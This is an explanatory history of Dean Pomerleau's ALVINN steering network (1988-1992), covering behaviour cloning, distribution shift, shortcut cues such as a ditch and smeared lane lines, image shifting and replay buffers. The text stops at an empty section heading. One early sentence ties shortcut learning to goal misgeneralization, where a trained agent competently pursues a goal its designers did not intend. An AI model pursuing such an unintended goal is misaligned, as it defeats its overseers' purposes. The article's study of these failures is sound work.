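# How early learned driving systems exposed distribution shift and shortcut learning

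## Basic ideas in learning to steer from examples

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a neural network that steered a van from camera images. Dean Pomerleau built it at Carnegie Mellon University and first described it in 1988. Pomerleau supplied pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction, and a training procedure adjusted the network until its outputs came close to the correct ones. Nobody programmed in a description of what a road looks like. Pomerleau's 1992 doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, reported that ALVINN could learn a new road from under five minutes of a person's driving and had driven at up to 55 miles per hour.

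The system also failed in two ways that engineers still run into. It steered badly in situations its training had not covered, a problem researchers now call distribution shift. It sometimes steered by features such as the grass beside a highway, which correlated with the correct steering on the training road but were unreliable elsewhere. Researchers now call this shortcut learning. It may be related to a problem in AI safety called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

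### From image to steering command

A computer stores a black-and-white image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A steering command can also be a number, such as the curvature of the arc the van should follow (one divided by the arc's radius, so zero means straight ahead). A steering network is a function that computes the command from the list, using adjustable numbers called weights.

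The basic element of such a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, describe this element as a building block of nearly all neural networks. If the road is bright and the ground beside it is dark, an element with large positive weights on the left-hand pixels gives a high value when the road lies to the left, and the network can use that value to support a left turn. Pomerleau found elements much like this inside ALVINN. A full network arranges many elements in layers and applies an S-shaped function to each sum before passing it on. This lets later elements respond to combinations of features. The standard version of ALVINN in Pomerleau's thesis had about four thousand weights.

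Training means finding good values for the weights. Write $\pi_w(x)$ for the command that the network gives for image $x$ when its weights are $w$, and $a_i$ for the correct command for the $i$-th training image $x_i$. A common measure of error over $N$ examples is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\pi_w(x_i) - a_i\bigr)^2 .$$

The weights start at random values, so the error starts high. An algorithm called back-propagation works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. The training program then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. (ALVINN spread its answer over a row of output units, one for each steering direction, but the principle is the same.)

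Nothing in this procedure refers to roads, lanes or grass, so any pattern of pixels that helps to predict the correct command can acquire large weights. Pomerleau's 1988 paper, *ALVINN*, presented it as a main attraction of the method that "the data, not the programmer" determined which features the system used. This also causes the trouble with roadside grass.

The learned function, usually called a policy, turns what a system observes into an action. The driver whose actions supply the correct answers is called the expert, even when that driver is a program. Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning (learning from examples that come with their answers) on recorded pairs of observation and expert action. In Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a person drives the van, the current camera image is the input, and the person's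 steering direction at that moment is the answer to match.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces behaviour cloning to a 1964 paper by Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith, "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems" (listed in Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow*). Teaching slides from Harvey Mudd College describe Widrow's first pole balancer, which used a single adaptive element. The element received the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn, and learned to reproduce the force that a working controller applied to the cart.

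### The hand-programmed alternative

Most road-following systems of the 1980s did not learn. A programmer chose the image features, wrote detectors for them, and wrote a rule to convert their positions into a steering direction. The most impressive result came from Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. In *Autonomous High Speed Road Vehicle Guidance by Computer Vision*, Dickmanns and Zapp (1988) tracked the markings at the road's edges using models of curvature and the laws of perspective. In the summer of 1987, the group's van covered more than 20 km of clear Autobahn at speeds up to 96 km/h, according to Dyna-Vision's timeline.

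ALVINN's nearest rival was a hand-written road-following program, also developed at CMU for the Navlab, the converted Chevrolet van that both systems drove. Pomerleau compared the two in 1988. On a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, the hand-written program drove at one metre per second, while ALVINN drove at half that speed with similar accuracy on a slower computer. They differed mainly in the labour required. The vision groups had spent many months on algorithms and tuning, whereas ALVINN needed half an hour of training once a program for generating practice road images existed.

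By 1992 ALVINN had overtaken the hand-coded systems. With equal computing resources, it drove CMU's vehicles four to six times as fast as each hand-coded system did on the type of road that system was designed for. Pomerleau conceded one advantage to the hand-coded systems. If a road doubles in width but is otherwise the same, a programmer can tell a hand-written program to look for the same edges further apart, while a network must be retrained. A second advantage, which matters more for what follows, is that programmers know which features a hand-written program uses because they chose them. Pomerleau had to work out ALVINN's features afterwards by inspecting its weights.

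### Recorded drives and real ones

The standard way to test a trained network is to hold back some of the recordings, run the network on them and compare its outputs with the expert's steering. A network that does well on inputs outside the training set has generalized, as Widrow and Lehr use the term. For a driving network this is an open-loop test, because the outputs don't control the vehicle. In one such test, Pomerleau used 66 images from a different stretch of the training road. The curvature chosen by the networks with the best output design differed from the human driver's by an average of about 0.003 per metre.

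Whether a network with this average error can drive depends on the direction of its errors and on how it responds once the van is off centre. An error of that size, always to the same side and never corrected, would carry the van about 3.7 metres sideways over 50 metres of road, roughly the width of a highway lane. (The displacement is about half the curvature error times the square of the distance.) If the errors vary between left and right, the van hardly leaves its line. Once the van is half a metre off centre, the view changes. A network that then steers back can hold the road for miles, while another with the same average error runs into the ditch. The recordings can't be used to tell the two apart because the expert kept to the middle of the road, so views from half a metre off are rare or missing.

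In a closed-loop test, the network drives, so its steering at one moment affects the image it gets next. Let $d_E$ be the distribution of situations along the expert's path, meaning which ones occur and how often, and let $d_\pi$ be the distribution when policy $\pi$ drives. An open-loop test on the expert's recordings estimates the average error under $d_E$, but safe driving depends on the errors under $d_\pi$, which arises only when the policy drives. A network that reads handwritten postcodes does not have this problem, because its answer for one envelope does not affect the next.

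The two tests can rank networks in opposite orders. De Haan and colleagues reprint an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared two driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The policies had identical architectures, but only one received the car's recent path as an input. That policy matched held-out recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 0.834 against 0.989, but it drove worse in the game.

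| | With recent path | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The spreads are wide, and the collision counts alone would be weak evidence. But the policy that looked worse on the recordings did better on all three driving measures, so anyone choosing between the two by open-loop error would have picked the wrong one.

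Open-loop tests are still useful. They take few resources and endanger nobody, and a network that cannot match the expert even on the expert's own path is unlikely to drive well. Pomerleau used them throughout the thesis to compare designs. He tested the early network trained on computer-drawn roads on new artificial images, and its output fell within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time. He then had it steer along a simulated road, a test he called "more informative", and took the best indication of its performance from drives in the van itself. A simulator can only test a network on the kinds of road that it draws. When the artificial roads in training curved less than the real one, the network could have trouble with a sharp bend.

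### Three ways to go wrong

The sharp bend is a case of distribution shift. The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the training data, and distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones met in use. For example, a network trained on dark asphalt between green verges might have to drive in snow, where road and verge are both white. The network's own steering did not cause this difference, since the van may be exactly in the middle of its lane and a human driver in the same place would face the same scene.

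Distribution shift can also occur when the road and the weather are just as they were in training. If a small steering error moves the van slightly to the right, towards the verge, the camera records a view that the expert's driving never produced. The network steers less reliably from that view, so its next error may be larger. This is self-caused shift, which arises because the learner's own actions lead it to situations the expert never visited. Pomerleau anticipated the problem in 1988, writing that a network must be shown "how to recover" from a mistake as well as how to drive accurately. The mathematics of how such errors accumulate came two decades after ALVINN. The more precisely the expert keeps to the centre, the worse the problem becomes, because the recordings contain fewer off-centre views.

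A shortcut, or spurious cue, is a cue that the learner relies on because it predicts the right answer in training, even though it doesn't in general. Pomerleau found one on a dirt road with a small, distinct ditch along its right side. The network learned to drive the road without difficulty, but when the van turned round and drove the other way, it swerved from one edge of the road to the other, though it stayed on the road. Inspection of the network's internal units showed that it had developed detectors for a ditch on the right as well as for the road, and the ditch was now on the left.

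Distribution shift is a change in the situations a policy meets, whereas a shortcut is part of the policy itself. The ditch detectors were already present on the outward drive, where they probably helped. De Haan and colleagues point out that relying on such a cue does no harm as long as training and use have the same distribution, because the cue still correlates with the right answer. The shortcut is exposed only when the distribution shifts, and the shift can seem trivial to a person, such as driving the same road in the opposite direction.

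Recordings can reveal some of these failures. If a person drives the snowy road and the network's answers on that recording are far from the person's, the open-loop test has detected the change in the world. It can also reveal a shortcut, provided the new recording includes a place where the cue no longer matches the right answer, such as the same dirt road driven in the opposite direction. Self-caused shift is harder to detect this way because a recording of good driving leaves out the situations that the network's own steering would create.

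Distribution shift and shortcut learning can occur together on a real road. Suppose a network has learned to steer by the dark edge of the grass, and snow covers the grass. Without that cue, the network steers wrongly. The van drifts, and within a second or two the camera is showing views from a position that no expert recorded. Training on pictures of snowy roads might correct the first error, but if they all come from a driver who stays in the middle of the lane, the network still has no example of how to return there.

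## Training on simulated roads, 1988 to 1990

In 1988 Pomerleau trained the first ALVINN entirely on images drawn by a computer program, not recorded while a person drove. The program could place the van anywhere, so the training data included views from the wrong part of the road. At the time he thought real images were impractical because the network would need a great many, covering a wide variety of conditions, and changing the camera's angle would mean collecting them all again.

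In a fuller report of January 1989, Pomerleau listed the main settings of the drawing program, which had nearly 200. They included the road's width, direction and curvature, the brightness of the road and of the ground on each side, shadows, obstacles, and the van's position relative to the centre of the road. The program drew a stretch of road from above, then used a model of the camera to work out the view from the van. Pomerleau varied the settings at random to make 1,200 images. Because the program had placed the road, it could also calculate the correct steering direction for every image.

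### The network and its "hill" of outputs

The main input was a grid of 30 by 32 brightness values from the video camera. Pomerleau used only the blue part of the colour signal, where the road contrasted most with its surroundings. A laser range finder, which measures the distance to objects, supplied a second grid of 8 by 32 values. One feedback unit brought the total to 1,217 inputs. These fed 29 hidden units (the elements between input and output), which fed 46 output units. The network therefore had more than 36,000 weights, about nine times as many as the standard 1992 version.

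Pomerleau noticed no loss of driving performance when he replaced the range finder's readings with a constant image of obstacle-free ground.

Of the 46 outputs, 45 represented steering directions, from a sharp left turn through straight ahead to a sharp right. Pomerleau defined the correct direction as the arc that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. For a van half a metre left of centre and pointing along a straight road, that arc curves right with a radius of about 49 metres.

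Pomerleau trained the network to produce a "hill" of outputs, instead of the simpler pattern of 1 for the correct unit and 0 for all the others. The correct unit had a target of 1.00, the four units on each side had targets of 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 in order of distance, and the rest had targets of zero. On the road, the computer steered in the direction represented by the unit with the highest output.

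The hill makes learning easier because it gives similar images similar answers. Suppose the road moves a few pixels to the right, just enough to make the next unit the correct one. Under the simple code, one output has to drop from 1 to 0 and its neighbour has to rise from 0 to 1. With a hill, every output changes only slightly.

Another option is a single output whose value gives the curvature directly. This value also changes smoothly, but it cannot represent two competing answers. If some features of the image favour a sharp left and others a sharp right, they cancel out and the van goes straight ahead.

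Pomerleau measured the difference for his thesis, using the 66 road images from the open-loop test described earlier. Networks trained to activate one unit had 34% more steering error than those that produced a hill, and networks with a single graded output had 59% more.

### From drawn roads to a real path

After about 40 passes through the 1,200 images, the network reached 90% accuracy on new simulated images and could steer for several miles without leaving the simulated road.

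The 400-metre run on the campus path, at half a metre per second, took over 13 minutes in sunny weather. Pomerleau expected large gains in speed from moving the network from an ordinary workstation to the Warp, a supercomputer also on board. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported that networks trained on simulated roads had since driven the path at up to 1.8 metres per second, in snow, rain, sun and cloud. (The thesis gives four miles per hour for the sunny run, which probably belongs to these later tests.)

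The network could drive from a camera even though it had never received a camera image in training. The low resolution of 30 by 32 pixels must have helped, because Pomerleau found it difficult to tell real roads from simulated ones at that size. These runs are good evidence that the simulated images covered changes in the weather, but they all used one single-lane path, so they are weak evidence about other roads.

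### The feedback unit

The 46th output indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the current image, and the computer fed this value back as an input with the next image. This information is useful because a bright band could be either a pale road between dark verges or a pale verge beside a dark road.

Let $f_t$ be 1 if the road is lighter than its surroundings in image $t$, and 0 if it is darker. The target for the feedback output is $f_t$, and the feedback input is $f_{t-1}$. These two values are almost always equal, because the road rarely changes from lighter to darker between one image and the next. Training could therefore bring the error on this output close to zero with weights that copy the feedback input to the output and make no use of the image.

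A network that did this would look excellent in an open-loop test that supplied the true value of $f_{t-1}$. On the road, however, the input is the network's own previous output, $\hat f_{t-1}$. Pure copying would give

$$\hat f_t = \hat f_{t-1} = \dots = \hat f_0 ,$$

so the first answer would persist indefinitely, right or wrong. If the van passed from pale concrete to dark asphalt, the output would not change.

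Pomerleau anticipated that the network might copy the feedback input instead of learning from the image, so he gave that input random values early in training. These values were unrelated to the road's brightness, so the network could reduce its average error only by using the pixels. Once it could produce the answer from the image, he replaced the random values with the correct ones. The training images were separate snapshots, so he supplied the brightness comparison that a previous image would have given.

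This is an early documented guard against a shortcut, but its effect is hard to judge. Pomerleau wrote that the extra information helped the network choose the correct direction, but he did not compare it with a network trained without the random values. Nothing in the second stage prevented training from increasing the weight on the old answer, either. He diagrammed a typical hidden unit that became more active when the road in the previous image was lighter, and that in turn supported "lighter" for the current image. The unit also had strong connections to the pixels, so the finished network seems to have combined the old answer with evidence from the camera, as Pomerleau wanted.

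Pomerleau had removed the unit by 1990. He explained in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that accurate road following did not require it, and that off the road there was no "road" whose brightness it could report. Removing an input is a more reliable way to keep a network from depending on it than randomizing it, provided the network can manage without it. Much later, driving networks that received a record of their past motion similarly learned to copy past actions.

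Pomerleau could take precautions with the feedback input because he had designed it himself and could predict that it would nearly duplicate the output. He could not do the same for the camera image, because any of its 960 pixels, alone or in combination, might correlate with the correct steering for reasons nobody had thought of.

### How road width shaped the detectors

Pomerleau diagrammed the weights into and out of each hidden unit and found that what the network had learned from the images depended heavily on the training set.

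When all the roads had the same width, most hidden units learned to detect whole roads in particular positions. Some responded to two or three positions. Such a unit might support both a slight left and a slight right turn, and the rest of the network then determined which was correct.

When the road's width varied widely, a typical unit detected only one edge. Such a unit supported a broad range of steering directions, and the network needed the units for the opposite edge to narrow the range.

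Suppose the left edge of the road is two metres to the left of the van's centreline. If the road is three metres wide, its centre is half a metre to the left, and the van should steer left. If the road is five metres wide, its centre is half a metre to the right, and the van should steer right. One edge is enough to locate the centre when the width is fixed, and a template for the whole road works well. But if the width varies, training has to find weights that take both edges into account, because the same left edge can require steering in either direction.

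The fixed-width network had in effect learned the width of its training roads, which other roads don't always share. No one had written that width into the program, and no one could look it up or change it afterwards. In *First Year End Report for Perception for Outdoor Navigation*, Thorpe and Kanade (1990), two senior members of the Carnegie Mellon group, identified this as the disadvantage of going straight from images to steering. ALVINN had no explicit representation of road width, "or even of 'road'", so it had to be retrained for a wider road.

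Pomerleau considered this same adaptability a main attraction of the method. Varying the width in training produced detectors that could handle varying widths, but only because he had thought to make width a setting in the program.

In his thesis, Pomerleau gave an example of a unit that he interpreted as an edge detector. He pointed out that it had large weights from the far right-hand column of the image, which did not fit this interpretation, and called them "puzzling". He concluded that reading weight diagrams by eye gives only a rough explanation of what a unit does.

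### Sharp bends and forks

The simulated roads could also omit conditions found on real roads. For example, a network trained on gentler curves steered badly on a sharp bend. Pomerleau gave no measurements of the bend or the steering error.

A test on new simulated images could not have shown that the real road had sharper bends, because the same program drew those images with the same range of curves as the training images. Curvature was one of the program's settings, so Pomerleau could have included sharper bends, but he first had to know that the real road contained them.

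The 1988 network also had trouble at forks, where it could produce two widely separated peaks of activity, one for each branch. The computer followed the higher peak, and a small difference between successive images could change which peak was higher. Pomerleau reported that the steering command often oscillated between the two directions as a result. A single graded output would have been no better, because a compromise between left and right would steer the van toward the ground between the branches.

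Either branch of a fork may be correct, depending on where the van is supposed to go. The image does not contain that information, so training on more pictures of forks would not have been enough to solve the problem. Pomerleau hoped to add a map so that the system could plan a route.

### Why Pomerleau gave up simulation

The first reason was time. Drawing the 1,200 images took about six hours on a Sun-4 workstation, and training took another 45 minutes on the Warp (the 1988 paper gives half an hour). That was tolerable for a single road but too slow for a system that was supposed to adapt quickly to new ones.

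A second reason was that drawn roads differed from real ones, and Pomerleau gave the sharp bend as an example. The third was that he could not see how to extend the method, because he judged that a program able to draw convincing multi-lane roads or open country would be prohibitively complex.

That last difficulty reduces the advantage over hand-programmed systems that Pomerleau had claimed in 1988. He did not have to program a description of roads into ALVINN itself, but he did have to build his view of how roads vary into the drawing program's settings, and each new type of road would have needed more such work.

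A person driving the van provided real images and matching steering directions with almost no labour. The 1988 paper had already proposed training this way, with two warnings. The network would perform poorly if the images were not varied enough to cover the conditions it would meet. It also had to learn to recover from mistakes, so it "must not solely be shown examples of accurate driving".

The simulated images had dealt with the second problem almost incidentally. The van's position was one of the settings chosen at random, so many images showed the road from off centre, each with the steering direction that led back. In 1988 Pomerleau suggested starting each network on simulated roads because a person's driving lacked such views, but he later shifted the real camera images instead.

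## Learning from a human driver without recovery examples, 1990 to 1992

By 1990 Pomerleau had replaced training on drawn roads with behaviour cloning, in which the network learned to copy a human driver's steering. He called this training "on-the-fly". As the person drove, the onboard computers took a new camera image every few seconds and adjusted the network's weights. After four or five minutes the network could take over the steering.

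The network was much smaller than the 1988 version, with 960 pixels feeding four or five hidden units and 30 outputs. Pomerleau kept the hill of outputs but let its peak fall between two units. The target for unit $i$ was

$$x_i = e^{-d_i^2/10},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance, counted in units, from unit $i$ to the correct direction. If the correct direction lay halfway between two units, both had a target of 0.98, the next ones out had 0.80, and so on down. On the road the computer steered by the hill's centre of mass instead of its single highest unit, so it could command arcs between the 30 fixed ones.

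### What a careful driver leaves out

In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau named two problems with learning from a human driver this way. One was the lack of recovery examples, which he had warned about in 1988.

The other problem was forgetting. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. On a long straight road, those examples all have nearly the same answer, so the training program can reduce the error by making "straight ahead" more likely for any image. Nothing counteracts this, because the bends from two minutes ago are no longer among the examples. The network would therefore tend to repeat the last steering it was trained on, driving straight on at the next bend after a long straight, or pulling to the right after a right-hand bend.

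Pomerleau traced both problems to back-propagation's need for examples that represent the whole task. The recording already included bends, so those examples only had to be kept, but the off-centre views had never been recorded.

Pomerleau first considered having the driver swerve on purpose to obtain off-centre views. Someone would have had to switch learning off each time the driver left the middle of the road and on again for the way back, so that the network copied only the return. Pomerleau wanted training to need little manual work. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different circumstances for the network to learn a general response, which would have taken a long time and been dangerous in traffic.

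### Moving the van in software

Pomerleau instead altered each camera image to show roughly what the camera would have recorded from a slightly different position. He made 14 more images from each original, so each moment of driving produced 15 training examples.

The calculation treated the ground as flat. Since the camera's height and angle were known, each pixel in the shifted image corresponded to a particular spot on the ground. The program found where that spot appeared in the original image and copied the brightness from there. The correspondence between pixels was always the same for a given movement of the van, so the program could compute it in advance. Producing a shifted image then took no longer than the usual step of reducing the camera picture to 30 by 32 pixels.

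When the Navlab van moves sideways, nearby ground shifts much further across the camera image than distant ground. The camera had a horizontal field of view of 42 degrees. Pomerleau reported that a sideways move of 0.6 metres shifted the road about a third of the way across the bottom of the image. Ten metres ahead, the camera sees a strip of ground about 7.7 metres wide, so the same move shifts the road by only about a thirteenth of the image's width. When the van rotates, near and far ground shift by about the same amount, roughly a seventh of the width for six degrees.

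This method required far less knowledge of roads than the earlier drawing program. It worked without identifying which parts of the picture were road, and the same code served for a dirt track and a highway. The method also left the scene unchanged, so any feature that ran alongside the road, such as a strip of grass, moved with the road in all 15 images and remained just as good a guide to steering.

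Hills and dips were usually too slight to invalidate the flat-ground assumption, but upright objects violated it badly. In images from the laser range finder, the method made trees lean because it treated the top of a trunk as distant ground. For those images, Pomerleau used a different formula that kept the trees upright by using the distance recorded in each pixel to shift it by the correct amount.

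### A steering label for a position nobody drove from

Each altered image needed its own steering direction. If the van appears half a metre too far right, the driver's actual command at that moment, perhaps straight ahead, is wrong for that image.

Pomerleau calculated the new answer with pure pursuit, a method that chooses the arc that will take a vehicle to a target point some distance ahead. *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm* (Coulter, 1992) reports that Carnegie Mellon researchers first used it in the early 1980s to bring a six-wheeled outdoor robot back onto a path. The method is named for the way the vehicle seems to chase a point that keeps moving along the path in front of it.

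Suppose the target lies a distance $l$ ahead of the van and $d$ to its left. The van must follow a circle of radius $r$ that starts in the direction it is facing, so the circle's centre is directly to its left at distance $r$. The target is on the circle if

$$(r-d)^2 + l^2 = r^2 .$$

Multiplying out and solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{l^2+d^2}{2d}.$$

The vehicle should turn left if $d$ is positive and right if $d$ is negative. If $d$ is zero, the target is straight ahead, so the vehicle should steer straight.

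The remaining step is to find $d$ for the altered image. Pomerleau took the target to be the point that the person's own steering arc would reach after the look-ahead distance. If the person is following a left-hand arc of radius $r_p$, that point lies to the left of straight ahead by

$$d_p = r_p - \sqrt{r_p^2 - l^2}.$$

If the software then moves the van a distance $s$ to the right and turns it to the right by an angle $\theta$, the target's distance to the left becomes

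$$d = \cos\theta\,(d_p + s + l\tan\theta).$$

With a look-ahead of 10 metres, which suits a speed of about 9 miles per hour, the formulas give these labels:

| Person's steering | Apparent change to the van | $d$ | Label for the altered image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 0.5 m to the right | 0.50 m | Left, radius 100 m |
| Straight | 0.5 m to the right, turned 3° right | 1.02 m | Left, radius 49 m |
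| Straight | 0.5 m to the right, turned 3° left | −0.02 m | Almost straight |
| Left, radius 50 m | None | 1.01 m | Left, radius 50 m |
| Left, radius 50 m | 0.5 m to the right | 1.51 m | Left, radius 34 m |
| Left, radius 50 m | 0.5 m to the left | 0.51 m | Left, radius 98 m |

The van is in the same place in the first three rows, but the label ranges from a fairly sharp left to almost straight, depending on which way the van is pointing. When it already points back towards the middle of the road, it needs hardly any correction. A network trained only on sideways shifts would have no examples of this difference. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) described a robot that kept drifting off a path until they added rotated images to the shifted ones.

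The look-ahead distance determines how sharply the network learns to return. For a small sideways error $d$ and look-ahead distance $l$, the curvature of the arc is close to $2d/l^2$, so halving the look-ahead distance makes the turn about four times as sharp. Coulter found that a short look-ahead brings a vehicle back quickly but with more oscillation, while a long one brings it back gradually and follows a winding path less closely. Pomerleau chose by trial the distance the van would cover in two to three seconds, and reported stable control with this rule from 5 to 55 miles per hour.

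Precision does not seem to have been essential. Coulter discovered that his group had been running pure pursuit for months with contradictory look-ahead distances of 18 metres and 4.5 metres in different parts of the code, and the vehicle had still followed most of its paths. The method assumes that the vehicle responds perfectly to every command, a limitation that matters more for fast driving. A real vehicle's steering lags, so the vehicle returns to the path later than the calculated arc implies. A sharp change of curvature at high speed can also make its rear end skid.

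Pomerleau also compared the arcs with human steering. He cited measurements by Reid, Solowka and Billing in which people driving at 50 km/h corrected a one-metre sideways displacement with arcs of 511 to 1,194 metres in radius. With a look-ahead of 2.3 seconds, or about 32 metres, the formula gives 511 metres, which matches the sharpest arc in that range. (Pomerleau printed 594 metres, which would correspond to a look-ahead of about 2.5 seconds.) For a one-degree heading error, the formula gives about 915 metres, within the range of 719 to 970 metres that people used. The calculated corrections were therefore plausible imitations of human steering, though sometimes a little sharp.

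Only one of the 15 labels came directly from the driver, and a formula supplied the other 14. This kept the driver's task easy, but every calculated label depended on the driver's steering at that instant. If the driver's attention lapsed and the van headed for the verge, the target point was on the verge too, and all 15 examples trained the network to steer there. In methods developed two decades later, an expert instead supplied the right action for situations the learner had actually reached.

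### Keeping the bends in memory

To prevent forgetting, Pomerleau stored 200 examples in a buffer. In each training cycle, the computers captured one camera image, made the 15 examples from it, swapped them for 15 old ones in the buffer, and adjusted the weights once using all 200. By 1992 a cycle took about 2.5 seconds on three workstations in the van. A network needed about 100 cycles, so it learned to drive from roughly 100 camera images, which the shifts and rotations turned into 1,500 examples.

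The buffer helps only if the right examples are discarded, so Pomerleau tried several rules for choosing them. With 15 new examples arriving every 2.5 seconds, discarding the oldest left only about the last 33 seconds of driving in the buffer, and a bend that lasted longer would have replaced everything else. Discarding examples at random kept some older ones for longer, but examples from a monotonous stretch of road would still gradually fill the buffer.

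Pomerleau then tried discarding the examples on which the network had the lowest error, reasoning that it had already learned them. But an example recorded during a lapse of attention has a high error, because it contradicts the rest of the data, so it would stay in the buffer until the network had learned to reproduce the driver's mistake. He could not discard the examples with the highest error as well, because a high error could also come from a new situation in which the driver had responded correctly. He solved this by also replacing some examples at random, so that every mistake would eventually be removed.

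Under his final rule, the program discarded the old example whose removal would bring the average steering direction in the buffer closest to straight ahead. After a series of right turns, for example, it would discard right turns first. If the average was already straight, the program discarded an old example with a similar direction to the new one, so a long straight road could not displace the examples of bends. The rule builds in the fact that left and right turns are equally common in the long run, which the network would otherwise have had to learn from a much longer drive.

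The settings changed across Pomerleau's publications. His journal paper *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the simplest version. His conference paper *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* came out earlier, but its settings are partway between that version and the thesis.

| | Pomerleau, journal paper (March 1991) | Pomerleau, conference paper (1990) | Thesis (1992) |
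| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sideways shifts | Seven each way, in steps of 0.25 m | Random, up to 1.25 m | Random, up to 0.6 m |
| Rotations | None | Random, up to 6° | Random, up to 6° |
| Examples discarded | Ten with the lowest error, five at random | Those closest in steering direction to the new ones | Those that bias the average steering direction |
| Training cycles | About 50 | About 50 | About 100 |
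| Driving time | About 5 minutes | About 5 minutes | About 4 minutes |

The largest shift fell from 1.75 metres to 0.6 metres. Pomerleau wrote that he had found the final values by experiment, and that he avoided extreme cases because a small network does better when it uses its capacity for situations that are likely to occur. For the same reason, the program rejected any combination of shift and rotation that required a sharper turn than the outputs could represent, and drew a new one.

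Large shifts also damage the images. If a shift of 0.6 metres moves the road a third of the way across the bottom of the picture, then a shift of 1.75 metres on the same camera would push almost all of the bottom row out of view, and the program would have to fill in the missing pixels with made-up ones.

### Three networks on a bicycle path

Pomerleau tested the shifted images and the buffer in the van. He trained three networks on a 150-metre stretch of paved, single-lane bicycle path that ended in a long right-hand bend. The networks trained on the same number of images and differed only in which images were used. Each network then drove at 4 miles per hour over a separate 100-metre stretch with a straight section and bends in both directions, while he measured by hand how far the van was from the centre.

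The network trained on camera images alone soon drove off the right side of the path. Pomerleau attributed this to the bend at the end of training, which had biased the network to the right.

The next network, trained with shifted and rotated images but no buffer, reached the end. It still averaged 28.9 cm right of centre and wandered a good deal, with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. The network trained with both techniques averaged 2.7 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 14.8 cm.

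The path averaged 2.9 metres wide and the van was 2.55 metres wide, which left about 17 cm to spare on each side. Given these distances, the network without the buffer must have driven with part of the van over the edge for much of the run, although it never lost the path. The network with both techniques probably strayed over the edge occasionally.

The test is strong evidence for combining the two techniques, since the networks controlled the van and the differences were large. It is weaker evidence of how much each technique contributed to recovery. Pomerleau did not include a network with a buffer but no shifted images, and the simplest network may have failed because of forgetting rather than a lack of recovery examples. Shifted images also help with forgetting, because even on a right-hand bend some of them require steering left or less sharply right. A network with a buffer of unaltered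 images would have kept training on straight sections and left bends, and its performance would have shown how much a network needs off-centre views once it has stopped forgetting.

In a separate test, when fewer fallen leaves covered the path, Pomerleau compared a network trained with both techniques against a person on the same 100 metres. Over three runs at 5 miles per hour, the network averaged 1.6 cm right of centre with a standard deviation of 7.2 cm. The person was steadier, with a standard deviation of 5.5 cm, but averaged 4.0 cm right of centre and seems to have slightly misjudged the middle of the van. The network's spread was about half that of the earlier test, which suggests that leaves on the path had considerably affected its driving in that test.

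### The smeared lane line

Shifting the images had also produced a shortcut. When the program simulates moving the van one metre to the right, the new view includes a strip of ground on the right that lies outside the original picture. The program must fill in these missing pixels, and there are more of them near the bottom of the image, where one metre of ground covers more pixels.

Pomerleau's first method gave each missing pixel the brightness of the nearest ground point that the camera had recorded. That point usually lay almost directly to the side, so the program filled the rest of the row by repeating the brightness at the edge of the original view. On a two-lane road with a white line along its right side, this stretched the line sideways into a bright smear where it met the edge of the original view.

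The length of the smear and the steering label both depended on how far the program had shifted the image. On a straight road, a shift of $s$ metres to the right calls for a left turn with a curvature of about $2s/l^2$, while the smear grows in proportion to $s$. A network could therefore infer the size of the correction from the smear without locating the road. Pomerleau found that the network did learn to depend on the smear, and that it drove poorly because real camera images contain no smears.

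Such a shortcut is especially bad for recovery. In training, an image without a smear was usually one the program had not shifted, so its label was the person's own steering direction, with no correction added. When the network drives, no image has a smear, even if the van has drifted half a metre towards the verge, so a network that relied entirely on the smear would not correct the drift. Pomerleau had added the shifted images to teach that correction, and the actual network presumably learned it only partly, to the extent that it also used the road.

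To address this, he filled in the missing pixels more realistically. The van usually travels parallel to the lane lines and road edges, so the new method took the brightness for a missing pixel from a recorded point further along a line parallel to the van's original heading. A painted line that left the original view now continued smoothly towards the bottom of the picture, much as the real line would have.

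To measure the difference, Pomerleau trained one network with each method on the same set of two-lane road images, then compared their steering with a person's on 100 other images from a real road. The average error fell 37%, from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

The test images came straight from the camera, with no shifts and therefore no smears, so the network trained on smeared images could not use its shortcut. If Pomerleau had tested on held-out shifted images, they would have contained smears too, and that network might have looked excellent. But this was an open-loop test on a person's driving, so most of the views were probably from near the middle of the lane. The test may understate the benefit of the better method, because relying on smears would do most harm when the van was off centre.

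With the 1988 feedback unit, Pomerleau had predicted the shortcut and randomized the input in advance, but here the cue was a by-product of a program he had written to make the training data more varied. More realistic filling made the cue less obvious, but an altered image can still carry traces of the alteration. In 2019, Bojarski and colleagues found a network steering by such traces, some apparently too faint for a person to see. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, reported the same kind of shortcut in images they had shifted using estimated distances.

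## Steering by the roadside grass, 1991 to 1992

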